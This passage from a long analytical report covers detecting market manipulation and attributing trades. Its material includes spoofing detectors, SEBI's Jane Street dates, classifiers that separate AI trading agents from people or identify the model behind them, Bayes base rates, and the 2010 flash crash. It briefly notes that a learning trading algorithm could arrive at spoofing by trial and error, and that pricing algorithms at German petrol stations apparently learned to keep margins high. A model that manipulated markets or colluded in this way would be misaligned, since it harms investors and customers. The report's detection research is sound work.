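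In *Detecting Multilevel Manipulation from Limit Order Book via Cascaded Contrastive Representation Learning*, Lin and Yang (2025) tested detectors on Nasdaq order book data for Cisco, Tesla and Intel from one day in January 2015. Real cases of manipulation were too scarce, so they inserted artificial ones. Each resembled account X's sequence, with a small genuine order on one side and a group of larger decoys on the other. Of the 66,524 orders in the test data, 3,350 (5%) belonged to the artificial cases.

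Their best detector had a recall of 95% and a precision of 40%. It caught about 3,190 of the manipulated orders and missed about 160, but it also flagged about 4,740 innocent ones, a false positive rate of about 7.5% of innocent orders. At that rate, the 1.25 million normal orders in one of the training sets would produce around 94,000 false alarms in three shares. Software can group neighbouring orders into one alert, so analysts would have fewer cases to review, but still far too many. Precision would also be lower in a real market if fewer than one order in 20 were part of a spoofing episode.

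Recall means little on its own. Another combination in the same experiment caught 99% of the manipulated orders, but it flagged about four-fifths of all orders to do so. Its precision was 6%, hardly better than the 5% it would have had by flagging every order.

A few labelled examples of manipulation seem very valuable. When Lin and Yang trained the best model's network on normal orders only, its recall was 73% and its precision 24%. The improved version had 388 manipulated orders in a training set of 1.24 million, and a better representation of the book's depth. A further comparison suggests that the labels helped even without the order-book data. On a 0-to-1 measure combining precision and recall, they raised the score from 0.26 to 0.51, and adding the improved representation of the book raised it to 0.68.

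A detector would probably do worse on real spoofing than these results suggest. The same procedure generated all the artificial episodes for both training and testing, drawing sizes and delays from fixed ranges, so a detector could score well by learning that procedure. The other traders' activity came from a recording, so they could not react to the decoys, and Lin and Yang had to script the reaction. Lin and Yang also treated the recorded data as free of manipulation because nobody had reported any, so any real spoofing in it would count as normal trading.

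### Tests with dates from enforcement cases

*Velocity- and Regime-Aware Detection of Intraday Options Market Manipulation, with Explainable Attribution* (Chen and Hybinette, 2026) uses dates from a regulator instead of artificial cases. The dates come from an interim order that India's securities regulator, SEBI, issued against the trading firm Jane Street in July 2025. SEBI alleged that the firm manipulated an index of bank shares on 18 days in 2023 and 2024. On most of these days, the firm allegedly pushed the index in one direction and then let it reverse, while holding large positions in options on the index. The order is contested, and the alleged manipulation has not been proven.

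The main detector was an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress ordinary data and then reconstruct it. It reconstructs unfamiliar data badly, so a large error indicates an anomaly. For each minute, Chen and Hybinette gave it the option's price, the volatility implied by that price, and how fast the option's delta was changing. Delta is how much an option's price moves when the index moves one point. A sudden push followed by a reversal makes delta change quickly twice.

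They trained seven models on data from 2022, which contained none of the alleged days, and used the eight days in 2023 to set the alert thresholds. They fixed these thresholds before looking at the 2024 labels. The test year had 209 trading days, ten of them on SEBI's list. Results for three of the seven models show the range:

| Model | Listed days found | Days flagged | Precision |
|:---|---:|---:|---:|
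| Autoencoder | 10 of 10 | 41 | 24% |
| Autoencoder with more complex architecture | 9 of 10 | 47 | 19% |
| Separate autoencoders for calm and volatile markets | 7 of 10 | 26 | 27% |

The separate autoencoders were meant to improve the baseline by comparing volatile days with other volatile days. This removed 15 alerts, but three of the ten listed days were no longer flagged. One of the three had the fastest change in delta of any day in 2023 and 2024. Manipulation can be hard to separate from ordinary volatility because a manipulator may choose a volatile day on purpose.

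The plain autoencoder flagged 31 days that were not on SEBI's list. If all of them were innocent, its false positive rate was 31 out of 199, or about 16%. But SEBI had first selected the 30 most profitable days for minute-by-minute review, so a day with the same conduct and a smaller profit might have been left off the list. The true rate is therefore between zero and 16%, and there is not enough data to narrow that range. The two highest-scoring unlisted days were 4 and 5 June 2024, when India's election results came out, and these could easily be false alarms.

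Chen and Hybinette suspect that missing labels explain much of the low precision. They point out that the features contributed to the unlisted alerts in almost the same proportions as on the listed days, with a similarity of 0.99 out of 1. This is weak support because there were only three features and the same model had flagged both groups of days as extreme, so some resemblance was likely whether or not anyone had manipulated the market. Chen and Hybinette concede that the shared profile could belong to extreme days in general.

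The second set of dates came from *SEC v. Patel*, a complaint filed in April 2026 that alleges more than a thousand episodes of driving up the prices of thinly traded American shares and then selling. The speed of price changes was almost useless for identifying these dates, because large price swings within a minute are common in such shares. A score based on a ten-minute rise that reverses within five minutes worked better. It ranked a day listed in the complaint above an unlisted day 91% of the time in one share and 81% in another.

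False alarms were much more common when Chen and Hybinette tested a wider group of shares from the complaint. An autoencoder with 22 features found 30 of 31 alleged cases but also flagged 28 of 49 comparison days, or 57%. Unlisted manipulation may account for some of these, as in India. Even so, a brokerage that had to investigate more than half of a share's ordinary days would soon stop taking the alerts seriously.

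### What regulators run

Regulators publish far fewer figures on their own alerts than on the volume of data they process. FINRA says it runs hundreds of surveillance algorithms and patterns, and its staff said in 2022 that people still reviewed everything the deep-learning models produced. The number of alerts those reviewers dismiss would be a better guide to accuracy than the count of 600 billion events. Without that number, the research results are the best public indication of how often such systems are wrong, although a regulator with better data may be wrong considerably less often.

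Brokers' own surveillance has well-documented weaknesses. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) has a chapter on manipulative trading, and the law firm McGuireWoods (2025) says recurring problems include poorly tuned alerts, weak documentation and too few reviews across products and customers. The Indian case shows why reviews across products matter. According to SEBI, the trades that moved the index were in bank shares and futures, while the profit came from options. An analyst who checked each market separately could have missed the connection.

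The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, is turning to AI while its workforce shrinks. CDO Magazine (2026) reported in May that the agency had cut its staff by 20% since fiscal 2024. Its chairman, Michael Selig, told Congress that it was using AI, automation and new surveillance systems to police the markets. The agency requested $11 million more for its data division in its 2027 budget proposal, according to FedScoop. In October, Selig was still describing the work as under construction, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets*.

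Britain's Financial Conduct Authority is considering AI for a later stage of the process. Its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, said in a draft speech in October that AI agents could help staff review cases and find gaps in intelligence, while human specialists would still make the difficult judgments (EconoTimes, *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews*). In December, Davis (2026) reported in *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* that agencies were also using AI to monitor financial exposures and communications.

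When a language model summarises a case, a detail it invents could end up in the evidence, whereas a false alert from a neural network takes up some of an analyst's time. AFM warns that language models may fill gaps in trading data with plausible errors, and advises against treating their output as evidence unless it is traceable to the source data and a person has reviewed it. For example, a model might write that account X cancelled its bids before the sale, when the messages show that it cancelled them 150 milliseconds after. The analyst needs to go back to the messages to catch the error.

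Performance can also deteriorate after a system goes into use, because trading systems may adapt to monitoring.

### Why an alert does not identify an AI agent

The alert describes Account X's conduct, and the messages would have the same three features whether a trader pressed a programmed hotkey, a fixed rule sent the orders, or an AI agent chose them. Three bids ten milliseconds apart suggest that software sent them, but don't show what kind of software it was or who decided to use it.

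Lin and Yang's published detector used prices, the sizes and speed of trades and cancellations, and the time between events. Chen and Hybinette's used market-wide data that did not identify accounts, so it can select a day for investigation but cannot show which account acted, the first question in attribution. On 10 July 2024, one of the listed days, the index barely moved in the final hour, and three of the seven models missed the day. But SEBI's records, which identify participants, showed that the firm accounted for more than 35% of all trading in the relevant futures during that hour.

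When the data include account codes, surveillance provides good evidence of which account acted. The sequence of events can also help establish cause, since it shows whether the price moved before or after the account's orders. Surveillance is little help in determining whether a person or an algorithm made the decisions. As AFM points out, a learning algorithm could arrive at account X's pattern by trial and error, because buy orders that attract other buyers let it sell at a better price. The order book would then look the same as if a person had spoofed on purpose.

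In principle, a supervised model could learn to recognise AI agents if it had enough orders reliably labelled by whether an agent placed them. Today's algorithm tags do not provide such labels, but a broker that keeps agents in dedicated accounts, as Robinhood does, could collect them more easily.

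## Telling a machine from a person by its trading

When an order has no reliable tag, an investigator can look at how the account has traded over days or weeks. This helps with the third attribution question, what kind of decision-maker chose the orders. It sometimes also helps with the second, because an abrupt change in an account's habits may mean another person or a program has taken control of it. The method works best on fast conventional programs. It works less well on AI agents, which are slower and do much of their trading in ways that resemble ordinary retail customers.

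### Five signals of automation

Reaction time is the strongest signal. A person takes about a quarter of a second to press a key in response to a change on a screen, and longer to decide on a trade. If an account repeatedly responds to price changes within 20 milliseconds, software must be sending the orders. A single fast response could be a coincidence, since a person's order may arrive just after the price moves. Slow responses don't rule out software, because a program can delay its orders.

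Programs also tend to place orders at regular intervals. A simple measure of this regularity is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between orders divided by the average gap. An account that places an order every 300 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of three seconds, has a coefficient of 0.01. Orders arriving at random would give about 1, and a person who trades in bursts with long breaks between them would probably score higher.

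Order sizes are a weaker clue. Yang, Qiao and colleagues, in *Gaussian process-based algorithmic trading strategy identification* (2015), cite research in which algorithmic traders concentrated on smaller trades, while people initiated most trades of 5,000 shares or more. Programs often split a large order to avoid moving the price. But a retail customer's orders are small anyway, so size is little help in telling whether a program or a person is trading an account with $1,700 in it.

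Hours of activity matter most in markets that rarely close, such as cryptocurrency and stock-index futures. An account that trades in every hour of the day for a week is not being traded by hand by one person, though it could be traded by a team working shifts.

The last signal is how a trader manages its holdings. According to Yang and colleagues, high-frequency traders and market makers tend to turn over their holdings at least five times a day and keep little or nothing overnight. The SEC lists ending the day with almost no holdings as a trait of high-frequency trading, along with very short holding periods and large numbers of quickly cancelled orders. Human day traders often sell everything before the close too, so frequent turnover is stronger evidence of a machine than holding little overnight.

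Turning such signals into fixed rules is difficult. Yang and colleagues tried volume and inventory rules that economists had devised to study the 2010 flash crash. Only 36% of about 120 busy accounts stayed in the same category for all four weeks. The researchers also had to loosen one threshold, because the original put almost all the largest accounts in a catch-all group when they belonged with the high-frequency traders.

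### What remains when the trader is slow

An agent that consults a language model usually needs seconds to act, so its reaction time doesn't distinguish it from a person. The best record of what else such agents do is *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, by Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026). They work for the laboratory that built the two trading systems they describe, so they knew which orders came from agents.

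The first system ran 3,505 agents with customers' real cryptocurrency for 21 days in February and March 2026. It called the model about every five minutes for each agent. The second let customers design agents to trade perpetual futures (futures with no expiry date) from June to August. Most of these agents traded pretend money at live prices. They ran at fixed intervals, between 15 minutes and four hours, or when a trigger they had set went off.

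A schedule like this can leave a trace, but the coefficient of variation may miss it. An agent that runs every 15 minutes may not trade on most runs, so one gap between its orders might be 15 minutes and the next three hours. Checking where each order falls within the quarter-hour works better. If nearly all of them arrive in the same few seconds, day and night, the account is probably on a timer. A ten-line script on a timer would leave the same trace, so this is evidence of software but not specifically of an AI agent.

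Inventory control did not distinguish agents from people in the second system. The agents held a position for a median of 2.05 hours, compared with 2.18 hours for a group of retail traders on the same exchange. About 78% of the agents' new positions were bets on rising prices, compared with 60% of the retail traders'. That difference is far too small to classify a single account, because most of the retail traders' bets were also on rising prices.

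The agents' use of leverage, the size of a position relative to the money backing it, was more distinctive. Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 closed positions into six groups by how volatile the market had been. Volatility was 5.7 times as high in the top group as in the bottom one, but median leverage was 5.0 in all six. This steadiness could help tell agents from people if people adjust their leverage to the market, but there is no matching figure for the retail traders, many of whom may also leave the setting alone.

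Much of this behaviour came from the software around the model. Customers set their agent's risk level with a slider, which strongly affected leverage. The software also showed agents a list of the three assets that had risen most, and they picked assets just inside the list about 1.75 times as often as those just outside it, under otherwise similar market conditions. An investigator who noticed a group of accounts favouring the top three might correctly trace them to one platform without learning which model they used.

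The agents in this record were consistent about when they became active and how much leverage they used, but much less so about what to buy. Barton and colleagues gave models each market situation three times and required them to trade. Claude Fable 5 changed its choice of asset or direction in 35% of situations, and two Qwen models did so in 90–95%. This evidence only partly supports the expectation of some people in the industry that agents will stand out by their consistency. Koltsova (2026), in *Your Next Toxic Flow Might Be Artificial*, advises brokers to treat accounts that are "too consistent" as a warning sign, but her article is an opinion piece by a marketing specialist and offers no data on how agents trade.

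Language models may also pick up human habits from their training data. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) found that models trading in a simulated market sold winning investments too readily and held on to losing ones, as people do.

### Inferring the goal behind the orders

The signals so far describe a trader's behavior, while inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the goal the trader appears to have. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a developer specifies a reward and the program learns which actions maximize it. The inverse method starts with the actions and looks for a reward that would make them sensible.

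Suppose two traders each hold ten futures contracts when sell orders start to pile up in the order book. One sells immediately at a small loss and the other buys more. If they repeat these choices in similar conditions, the first seems to care a lot about holding no contracts, while the second seems to be betting on a recovery. Counting their orders might not reveal this difference, because both could trade the same number of contracts a day.

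Yang and colleagues describe each moment by five variables: the order-book imbalance at four price levels and the trader's own holdings. Each variable can be low, neutral or high, which gives 3⁵ = 243 possible states. In each state the trader chooses an action, such as placing or cancelling an order at a particular price level. The value of action *a* in state *s* is:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (expected value of the state that follows)

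Here *r* is the immediate reward, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives less weight to later rewards. If the trader acts sensibly, the action it chose should be worth at least as much as any alternative:

Q(s, chosen action) ≥ Q(s, any other action)

The method searches for values of *r* that satisfy this condition in every state observed. Many do, including a reward of zero for everything, which makes all actions equally good. A linear version of the method therefore chooses the reward that makes the trader's actions beat the alternatives by the widest margin. This version assumes that the trader has one best action in each state.

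Real traders don't always act the same way in the same state. In one example state from Yang and colleagues, the trader's most common action made up only 26% of the actions taken. Their preferred version uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that treats the reward as uncertain and assumes similar states have similar rewards. It updates its estimate with each observed action, allows for different actions in the same state, and works better when some states never occur.

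The researchers tested both versions on a month of order records for the E-mini S&P 500, a heavily traded stock-index future at CME. Around 10,000 accounts traded it on a typical day, and the main test used the ten with the highest volume. The researchers took four two-hour samples per account per day for 20 days, or 80 samples per account. They estimated a reward function from each sample, then trained a standard classifier to tell two accounts apart, using 60 samples for training and 20 for testing. They repeated this 100 times for every pair, and accuracy averaged 96.5% with the Gaussian process version and 60.4% with the linear one, compared with 50% for guessing.

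The 96.5% accuracy is probably somewhat too high. The two morning samples overlapped by an hour, as did the two afternoon ones, and the researchers split the samples into training and test sets at random. About three-quarters of the test samples would therefore have shared an hour of trading with a training sample. Accuracy also varied between pairs of accounts, falling to 80% for the pair that was hardest to separate.

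More importantly, the test did not separate machines from people. The researchers chose ten high-frequency traders' accounts, so presumably all of them used software. The classifier also chose between only two candidates at a time, and picking one trader out of 10,000 would be much harder. Yang's thesis, *Behavior Based Algorithmic Trading Strategy Identification*, comes closer to testing whether the method can recognise a type of trader. The linear version of the method separated high-frequency trading from other strategies with more than 90% accuracy, but only in a simulated market.

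The audit trail already identifies the account, so this method is useful in practice for comparing accounts. If trading in two supposedly unrelated accounts appears to serve the same unusual goal, one program may be running both. If an account's apparent goal changes overnight, its owner may have replaced the software.

The method would work poorly on most AI agents. The ten accounts were among the busiest in a market that often traded over three million contracts a day, whereas a retail agent that places two orders a day would take months to visit even a fraction of the 243 states. The method also assumes that the goal stays the same while the data accumulate, but an agent's owner can change the goal with a one-sentence instruction.

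### Detecting a switch to software at petrol stations

Another approach is to compare a trader with its own past. In the best-known example, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied whether pricing software had weakened competition among petrol stations in Germany, where it became widely available in 2017. They had frequent price data for every station in the country from January 2016 to December 2018, but no list of which stations had adopted the software or when.

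They inferred adoption from three habits that the software's makers promised to change:

- how many times a day the station changed its price
- the average size of those changes
- how quickly it responded when a rival changed its price

For each habit at each station, they used the Quandt likelihood ratio test to look for a structural break, a date after which the data follow a different pattern. In its simplest form, the test compares two descriptions of the data for every possible week. One uses a single average for the whole period, and the other separate averages before and after that week. The F-statistic measures how much better the second description fits, and the week with the highest F-statistic is the best candidate for the break. If a station changed its price four times a day until June 2017 and nine times a day afterwards, the statistic would peak in June.

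A single break could have many causes, so the researchers counted a station as an adopter only if at least two of the three habits broke within four weeks of each other. About 30% of stations met this condition, and most of the breaks came in mid-2017.

Assad and colleagues reported in their 2021 working paper that adopting pricing algorithms raised the average station's margin, the gap between its retail price and the wholesale price, by about 0.8 cents per litre, or 9%. Margins did not change significantly at stations with no competitor in their postcode. In areas with two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted an algorithm, but rose by 3.2 cents, or about 38%, if both did. The increase took about a year to appear, which could mean that the algorithms gradually learned not to undercut each other.

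The 38% is less certain than the 9%, because a 2020 version of the study, listed under Assad, put the increase at 28%. The published article has the same qualitative finding and extends it to areas with three stations, where margins rose only if all three adopted.

All these results depend on classifying the stations correctly, and some could be misclassified by chance. If each habit has one break, and the three breaks fall in random weeks over the three years, the probability that at least two land within four weeks of each other is about 15%. That is half the share of stations that the study counted as adopters. Requiring each break to be statistically significant would lower this figure, and the concentration of breaks in mid-2017 makes chance an unlikely explanation for most of them. But that concentration doesn't show which stations were misclassified.

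Other mistakes would be systematic. A new manager might change prices more often and also charge more, in which case the researchers would wrongly attribute the higher margin to software. They tried to avoid this by predicting each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. This deals with differences between managers but not with a brand-wide change of policy. Shell had introduced price matching in 2015, for example, and a similar policy during the study could have changed several pricing habits at once without any new software.

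The test could also miss adopters. Firms had used simpler pricing software for decades, so a station with no break may have been automated all along, and a station with a break may have replaced one program with another. Random errors of both kinds would tend to hide the effect of adoption, because each group would contain stations that belonged in the other.

A broker could apply the same test to a customer's order sizes, trading hours and response times. If all three changed in the week of 8 June, the broker would have good reason to ask the customer what happened that week. It would only need to know how this customer used to trade, not how AI agents trade. The test would not work on an account that a customer opens especially for an agent, because there would be no earlier trading to compare.

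### Recognising language models by their actions

In 2026 several research teams tried to identify AI agents directly. Most studied agents that browse websites, where a site's owner can record every click, scroll and keystroke.

*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) compared seven browsing agents with 56 students who booked flights, shopped and posted on a forum on a test website. Its classifier detected all seven agents from differences in typing, scrolling and mouse movement, while a commercial detector from the internet company Cloudflare caught one. An exchange doesn't receive this behavioral data with an order, but the broker might have it if the agent uses its website.

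A broker that already looks for bots may still miss agents. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues, 2026) found that three detectors trained to separate humans from bots classified between 30% and 39% of agent sessions as human. After the researchers retrained the detectors with a third category for agents, the detectors caught every agent session. They relied mostly on the behavior of the tool that controlled the browser, which clicked on buttons without first moving a pointer to them. The researchers had expected agents to stand out by pausing while the model ran and then acting in a burst. A conventional bot using the same tool would presumably click on buttons in the same way as the agents did.

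*Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) reports tests of four classifiers on 24 visits by humans, 360 by ordinary bots and 216 by AI agents. The classifiers recognised all the human visits, and their only errors were confusing ordinary bots with AI agents. The equivalent in trading would be establishing that software placed an order but not whether an AI agent chose it.

Identifying which model runs an agent is harder still. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) recorded 14 language models looking up facts on Wikipedia and shopping on Amazon, then trained a classifier to identify each model from its actions. The classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 96% for the most recognisable model and 45% for the least, compared with about 7% for guessing. The main clue was timing, such as the length of the pauses before actions and how much they varied. Adding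 random delays lowered the classifier's scores, but retraining it on delayed actions largely restored them.

The classifier did little better than chance when the same models ran in a different harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. It worked again after training on both harnesses, but an investigator may not have examples from the harness that a suspect used. The classifier also needed to observe a lot of activity. Its average score was 0.27 after ten actions, 0.56 after 50 and 0.72 after 100.

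An exchange could wait weeks for a retail agent to place 100 orders. A broker can collect data faster because it also sees each time the agent fetches a price or checks a balance. Robinhood records about 200 tool uses per agent customer per day, so one day of its records might be enough if tool use is as revealing as browsing. *AgentTrace* (2026) studies a similar problem, using records of how agents use software tools to check whether a cheaper model is being passed off as GPT-4o. Nobody seems to have tried this approach on a broker's records.

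Asking an agent questions may be easier than analysing its trades. In *CAPTA*, Yan, Huang and Duan (2026) identified with 99% accuracy which of 25 models was behind an agent, using its answers to ten multiple-choice questions. The questions test preferences and have no right answer. Asked 20 times to choose a colour of the rainbow, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 chose blue every time, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.7-Flash always chose red. A broker could put such questions in a security check at login, but an exchange cannot get answers from an order. An investigator who arrives a month later may find that the agent's owner has switched models.

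Even a correct identification may be too general. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) points out that evidence identifying a model family does not establish which version was running. If only one version misreads stock splits, an exchange cannot determine whether that fault caused a sale just by knowing that the agent used some kind of Claude or GPT model.

No published study appears to have tested whether language-model agents can be identified from real market orders. Some classifiers are built to detect bots among blockchain addresses, but they cover bots of every kind. The closest work only suggests possible signals. In *Can Large Language Models Execute Parent Orders?* (2026), for example, models split large orders into smaller ones using data from the Shenzhen stock exchange, and they traded early where people tend to delay until the deadline. This difference could become a useful clue,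 but it comes from one way of prompting the models, and a customer could reverse it by telling the agent to wait.

### Why most flagged customers could be human

Even a good test can be wrong about most of the people it flags if AI agents are rare. Bayes' rule shows by how much. Let A mean that a customer uses an agent, N that the customer does not, and F that the test flags the customer. The rule gives the probability of each explanation once the flag has appeared:

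P(A given F) = P(F given A) × P(A) ÷ P(F)

P(N given F) = P(F given N) × P(N) ÷ P(F)

Dividing the first line by the second removes P(F), which is awkward to calculate, and leaves the odds form of the rule:

P(A given F) ÷ P(N given F) = [P(F given A) ÷ P(F given N)] × [P(A) ÷ P(N)]

The left side is the odds that a flagged customer uses an agent. The first bracket is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often the test flags agent users than other customers. The second bracket is the prior odds, which are the odds before the test.

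Robinhood's figures from early July show roughly 70,000 agent accounts and 27.7 million customers. If each account belonged to a different customer, the prior odds that a customer used an agent were 70,000 to 27,630,000, or about 1 to 395. A test that catches 95% of agent users and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19, so the odds after a flag would be 19 to 395. About 4.6% of the flagged customers would be using an agent.

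The table gives the same calculation in numbers of customers. It also shows the results with a false positive rate of 0.1%, and with the 150,000 agent customers that Robinhood reported in September, keeping the total at 27.7 million customers.

| Agent customers | False positive rate | Agent customers flagged | Others flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 70,000 | 5% | 66,500 | 1,381,500 | 4.6% |
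| 70,000 | 0.1% | 66,500 | 27,630 | 71% |
| 150,000 | 5% | 142,500 | 1,377,500 | 9.4% |
| 150,000 | 0.1% | 142,500 | 27,550 | 84% |

Reducing the false positive rate makes far more difference than catching the last 5% of agents. With 70,000 agent customers and a 5% false positive rate, even if a test caught every agent, only 4.8% of the customers it flagged would be agents.

Combining signals can help if they are independent. Two independent signals, each with a likelihood ratio of 19, have a combined ratio of 361, which raises the 4.6% to about 48%. But regular timing and round-the-clock activity may both come from the same scheduler, in which case the second signal adds very little. The prior odds are also much higher among accounts that send orders through an API than among all customers, although that group contains most of the ordinary scripts that a test would confuse with agents.

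Such a test is useful to outsiders, including exchanges, academic researchers and the market makers that execute Robinhood's orders. Robinhood does not need one for the agents in its dedicated accounts, because it already knows which accounts those are. Market makers also have a commercial reason to identify agents. The Information points out that if agents act on news faster than people do, market makers could find agents' orders less profitable and might then pay Robinhood less for them.

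Brokers do face the problem with undeclared agents, such as one that logs in to a customer's ordinary account through a web browser. Nobody knows how many there are, so the prior odds are a guess. If there were 7,000 among the same 27.7 million customers, only 19% of the customers flagged by even the test with a 0.1% false positive rate would be agents. A broker that froze every flagged account would lock out about four people for every undeclared agent it caught.

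## Reconstructing the cause of a crash

An investigator may know which program sent an order but not how much that order contributed to the crash that followed. Establishing cause, the fourth attribution question, means putting everyone's orders back in sequence and working out what would have happened if one participant had stayed away. American regulators attempted this after the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when share indices fell 5–6% in minutes and recovered almost as quickly. They identified the account that later got most of the blame within five days, but took almost five months to explain its part. Five years passed before prosecutors charged a different trader, whose orders had been in the same order book that afternoon.

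### Collecting the evidence

The SEC and the CFTC investigated jointly and published *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) 12 days after the crash. It set out six working hypotheses, including that selling in index futures had spread to individual shares and that exchanges' differing rules for slowing trading had made matters worse. Their staff had found no evidence of a typing error, hacking or terrorism but could not completely rule these out.

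Investigators had already narrowed the search in the market where the trouble seemed to begin, the E-mini S&P 500, a stock-index future traded at CME. About 250 firms had handled E-mini trades for thousands of accounts between 2 and 3 p.m., and the CFTC concentrated on the ten accounts with the largest bets on rising prices and the ten with the largest bets on falling prices. Most of these accounts had both bought and sold, but one had only sold, from about 2:32 to 2:51. The CFTC's chairman described that account to Congress on 11 May.

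That was far from proof that this account caused the crash. Berman (2010), who worked at the SEC, pointed out in *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* that half of the account's sales came after 2:45, when the price was already recovering. The investigators needed to see the orders that had been waiting in the book. For the E-mini, this took the CFTC a few weeks, because the contract trades on a single exchange. Shares trade on many venues, each with its own data formats, so a dedicated SEC team spent three months getting the records into one database. The SEC had analysed more than 19 billion traded shares for the preliminary report alone, according to Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010).

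People who knew the data warned the SEC that it could not reconstruct trading to the millisecond, so the agency mostly worked minute by minute. Berman said he could have given his speech months earlier if the Consolidated Audit Trail, then only a proposal, had existed.

Meanwhile, teams of 20 or more SEC staff interviewed trading firms and exchanges, holding three or four interviews a day at the peak. Firms said they had pulled back because prices were moving too fast and they could not tell whether the prices were real. The staff had expected to hear about incompatible exchange rules. The interviews were essential because order data can show that a firm withdrew but not why. They are weaker evidence than the data, however, because a firm that had abandoned the market would prefer to describe its withdrawal as prudent.

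### The sale of 75,000 contracts

The final report came out on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprinted an edited version of its summary. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a fall. The report did not name the company, but it was widely identified as Waddell & Reed. It used an execution program that followed a simple rule:

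Target sales = 9% × contracts traded over the previous minute

The program did not account for price or time. If 20,000 contracts had changed hands in the previous minute, it would aim to sell 1,800. If fast traders then passed the same contracts back and forth until volume reached 40,000, it would aim to sell 3,600, even though no new buyers wanted to hold them. In a similar earlier sale, the same company combined manual trading with programs that accounted for price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. This time the whole sale took about 20 minutes.

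The table combines the official sequence with the figures that Berman gave for orders to buy.

| Time (Eastern) | Events in the E-mini |
|:---|:---|
| Morning | The book holds orders to buy about 100,000 contracts |
| 2:32 | The program starts selling, with fewer than 50,000 contracts of buy orders left |
| 2:40 | About 15,000 contracts of buy orders remain |
| 2:41–2:44 | The price falls about 3%. High-frequency traders, which had accumulated about 3,300 contracts, sell about 2,000 |
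| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings. The price falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | Fewer than 1,050 contracts of buy orders remain, and CME's automatic safeguard pauses trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price soon starts to recover |
| 2:51 | The program finishes |

Most traders could not easily have seen this coming. Buy and sell orders near the current price stayed plentiful for most of the afternoon, so spreads looked normal while the deeper part of the order book emptied.

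Individual shares also ran short of buyers after 2:45. Many firms' systems paused automatically, and some firms stopped trading altogether. Sell orders were then filled at stub quotes, the placeholder prices that market makers post to meet a duty to quote, which were sometimes as low as a cent. The exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. Minute-by-minute data were enough to show that the shortage of buyers in shares followed the one in futures.

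### Would it have happened without the sale?

The but-for test can also measure a participant's contribution, as the part of the fall that would not have occurred without them. But these contributions may not add up to the size of the fall. In the 8% fall at the start of this report, the sale contributed all 8 points by this measure and the two cancellations contributed 6, for a total of 14. Anyone who claims that somebody caused "40% of the crash" therefore needs another way to divide responsibility.

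The official figures allow a rough estimate of what would have happened on 6 May 2010 without the mutual fund's selling program. Between 2:32 and 2:45, traders who were building up lasting positions sold more than 80,000 contracts and bought only about 50,000, leaving about 30,000 for short-term traders to absorb. The program accounted for about 35,000 of the sales. Without it, these traders would have sold a little over 45,000 contracts, fewer than they bought. This supports the official account, but it assumes that everyone else would have traded the same way, and some of the buyers presumably bought because the price was falling.

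The exchange disagreed that the sale was disruptive, pointing out that it made up 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume and less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the decline (CME Group, 2010). These figures are consistent with the official ones. Volume includes a contract each time it changes hands, so a firm that buys and resells the same contract all afternoon has a large share of volume but puts little lasting pressure on the price. A seller that never buys back can affect the price much more than its share of volume suggests.

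CME Group's argument about timing was better, since the program sold more than half of its contracts while the market was rising. The official times imply that the program sold about 2,700 contracts a minute before the pause and about 6,700 a minute afterwards. Selling at that pace was not enough to push the price down once buyers had returned, so any explanation of the crash also has to explain why the buyers had left. CME Group was not neutral, since it ran the market and had told Congress in May that it had found no evidence of improper trading by its customers.

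Other critics thought the regulators had not proved their case. In *Flash crash report is superficial and disappointing*, Varma (2010) dismissed the claim that trading among fast firms had led the program to sell faster as "pure speculation". He wanted a simulation, or at least a comparison with other days when someone had quickly sold a few thousand contracts. He also objected that prices fell and orders vanished within the same minute, so minute-by-minute data could not show which happened first.

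Berman replied to some of this criticism, though not to Varma by name. He said the sale had changed other traders' behaviour and that the effect took several minutes to work through the market. This could explain why the sale and the price did not move together, but it also makes the claim harder to test, because a delayed, indirect effect is compatible with many price patterns. The more cautious reading is that the sale helped to trigger a crash in a market that was already short of buyers. Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner, described it in much the same way in *Crash Cart*, saying there was "no one culprit".

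### Sorting 15,000 accounts

Unlike outside critics, the CFTC's economists could see which account was on each side of every trade. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used these records to study more than 15,000 accounts that traded the E-mini from 3 to 6 May. An early version of their analysis informed the official report.

They first looked for intermediaries, traders that buy and sell all day without holding much. Let V be the number of contracts an account traded in a day and Nₜ its net position at the end of minute t, with 405 minutes in the day. An intermediary had to trade at least ten contracts on one of the three days before the crash, and to meet two conditions on average over those days:

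|N₄₀₅| ÷ V ≤ 5%

√[average over all minutes of ((Nₜ − N₄₀₅) ÷ V)²] ≤ 0.5%

An account that traded 10,000 contracts every day could therefore finish no more than 500 contracts up or down on average. During the day, its position could typically differ from where it finished by only about 50. The remaining rules were simpler:

| Category | Rule |
|:---|:---|
| High Frequency Traders | The 16 intermediaries with the most trades |
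| Market Makers | All other intermediaries |
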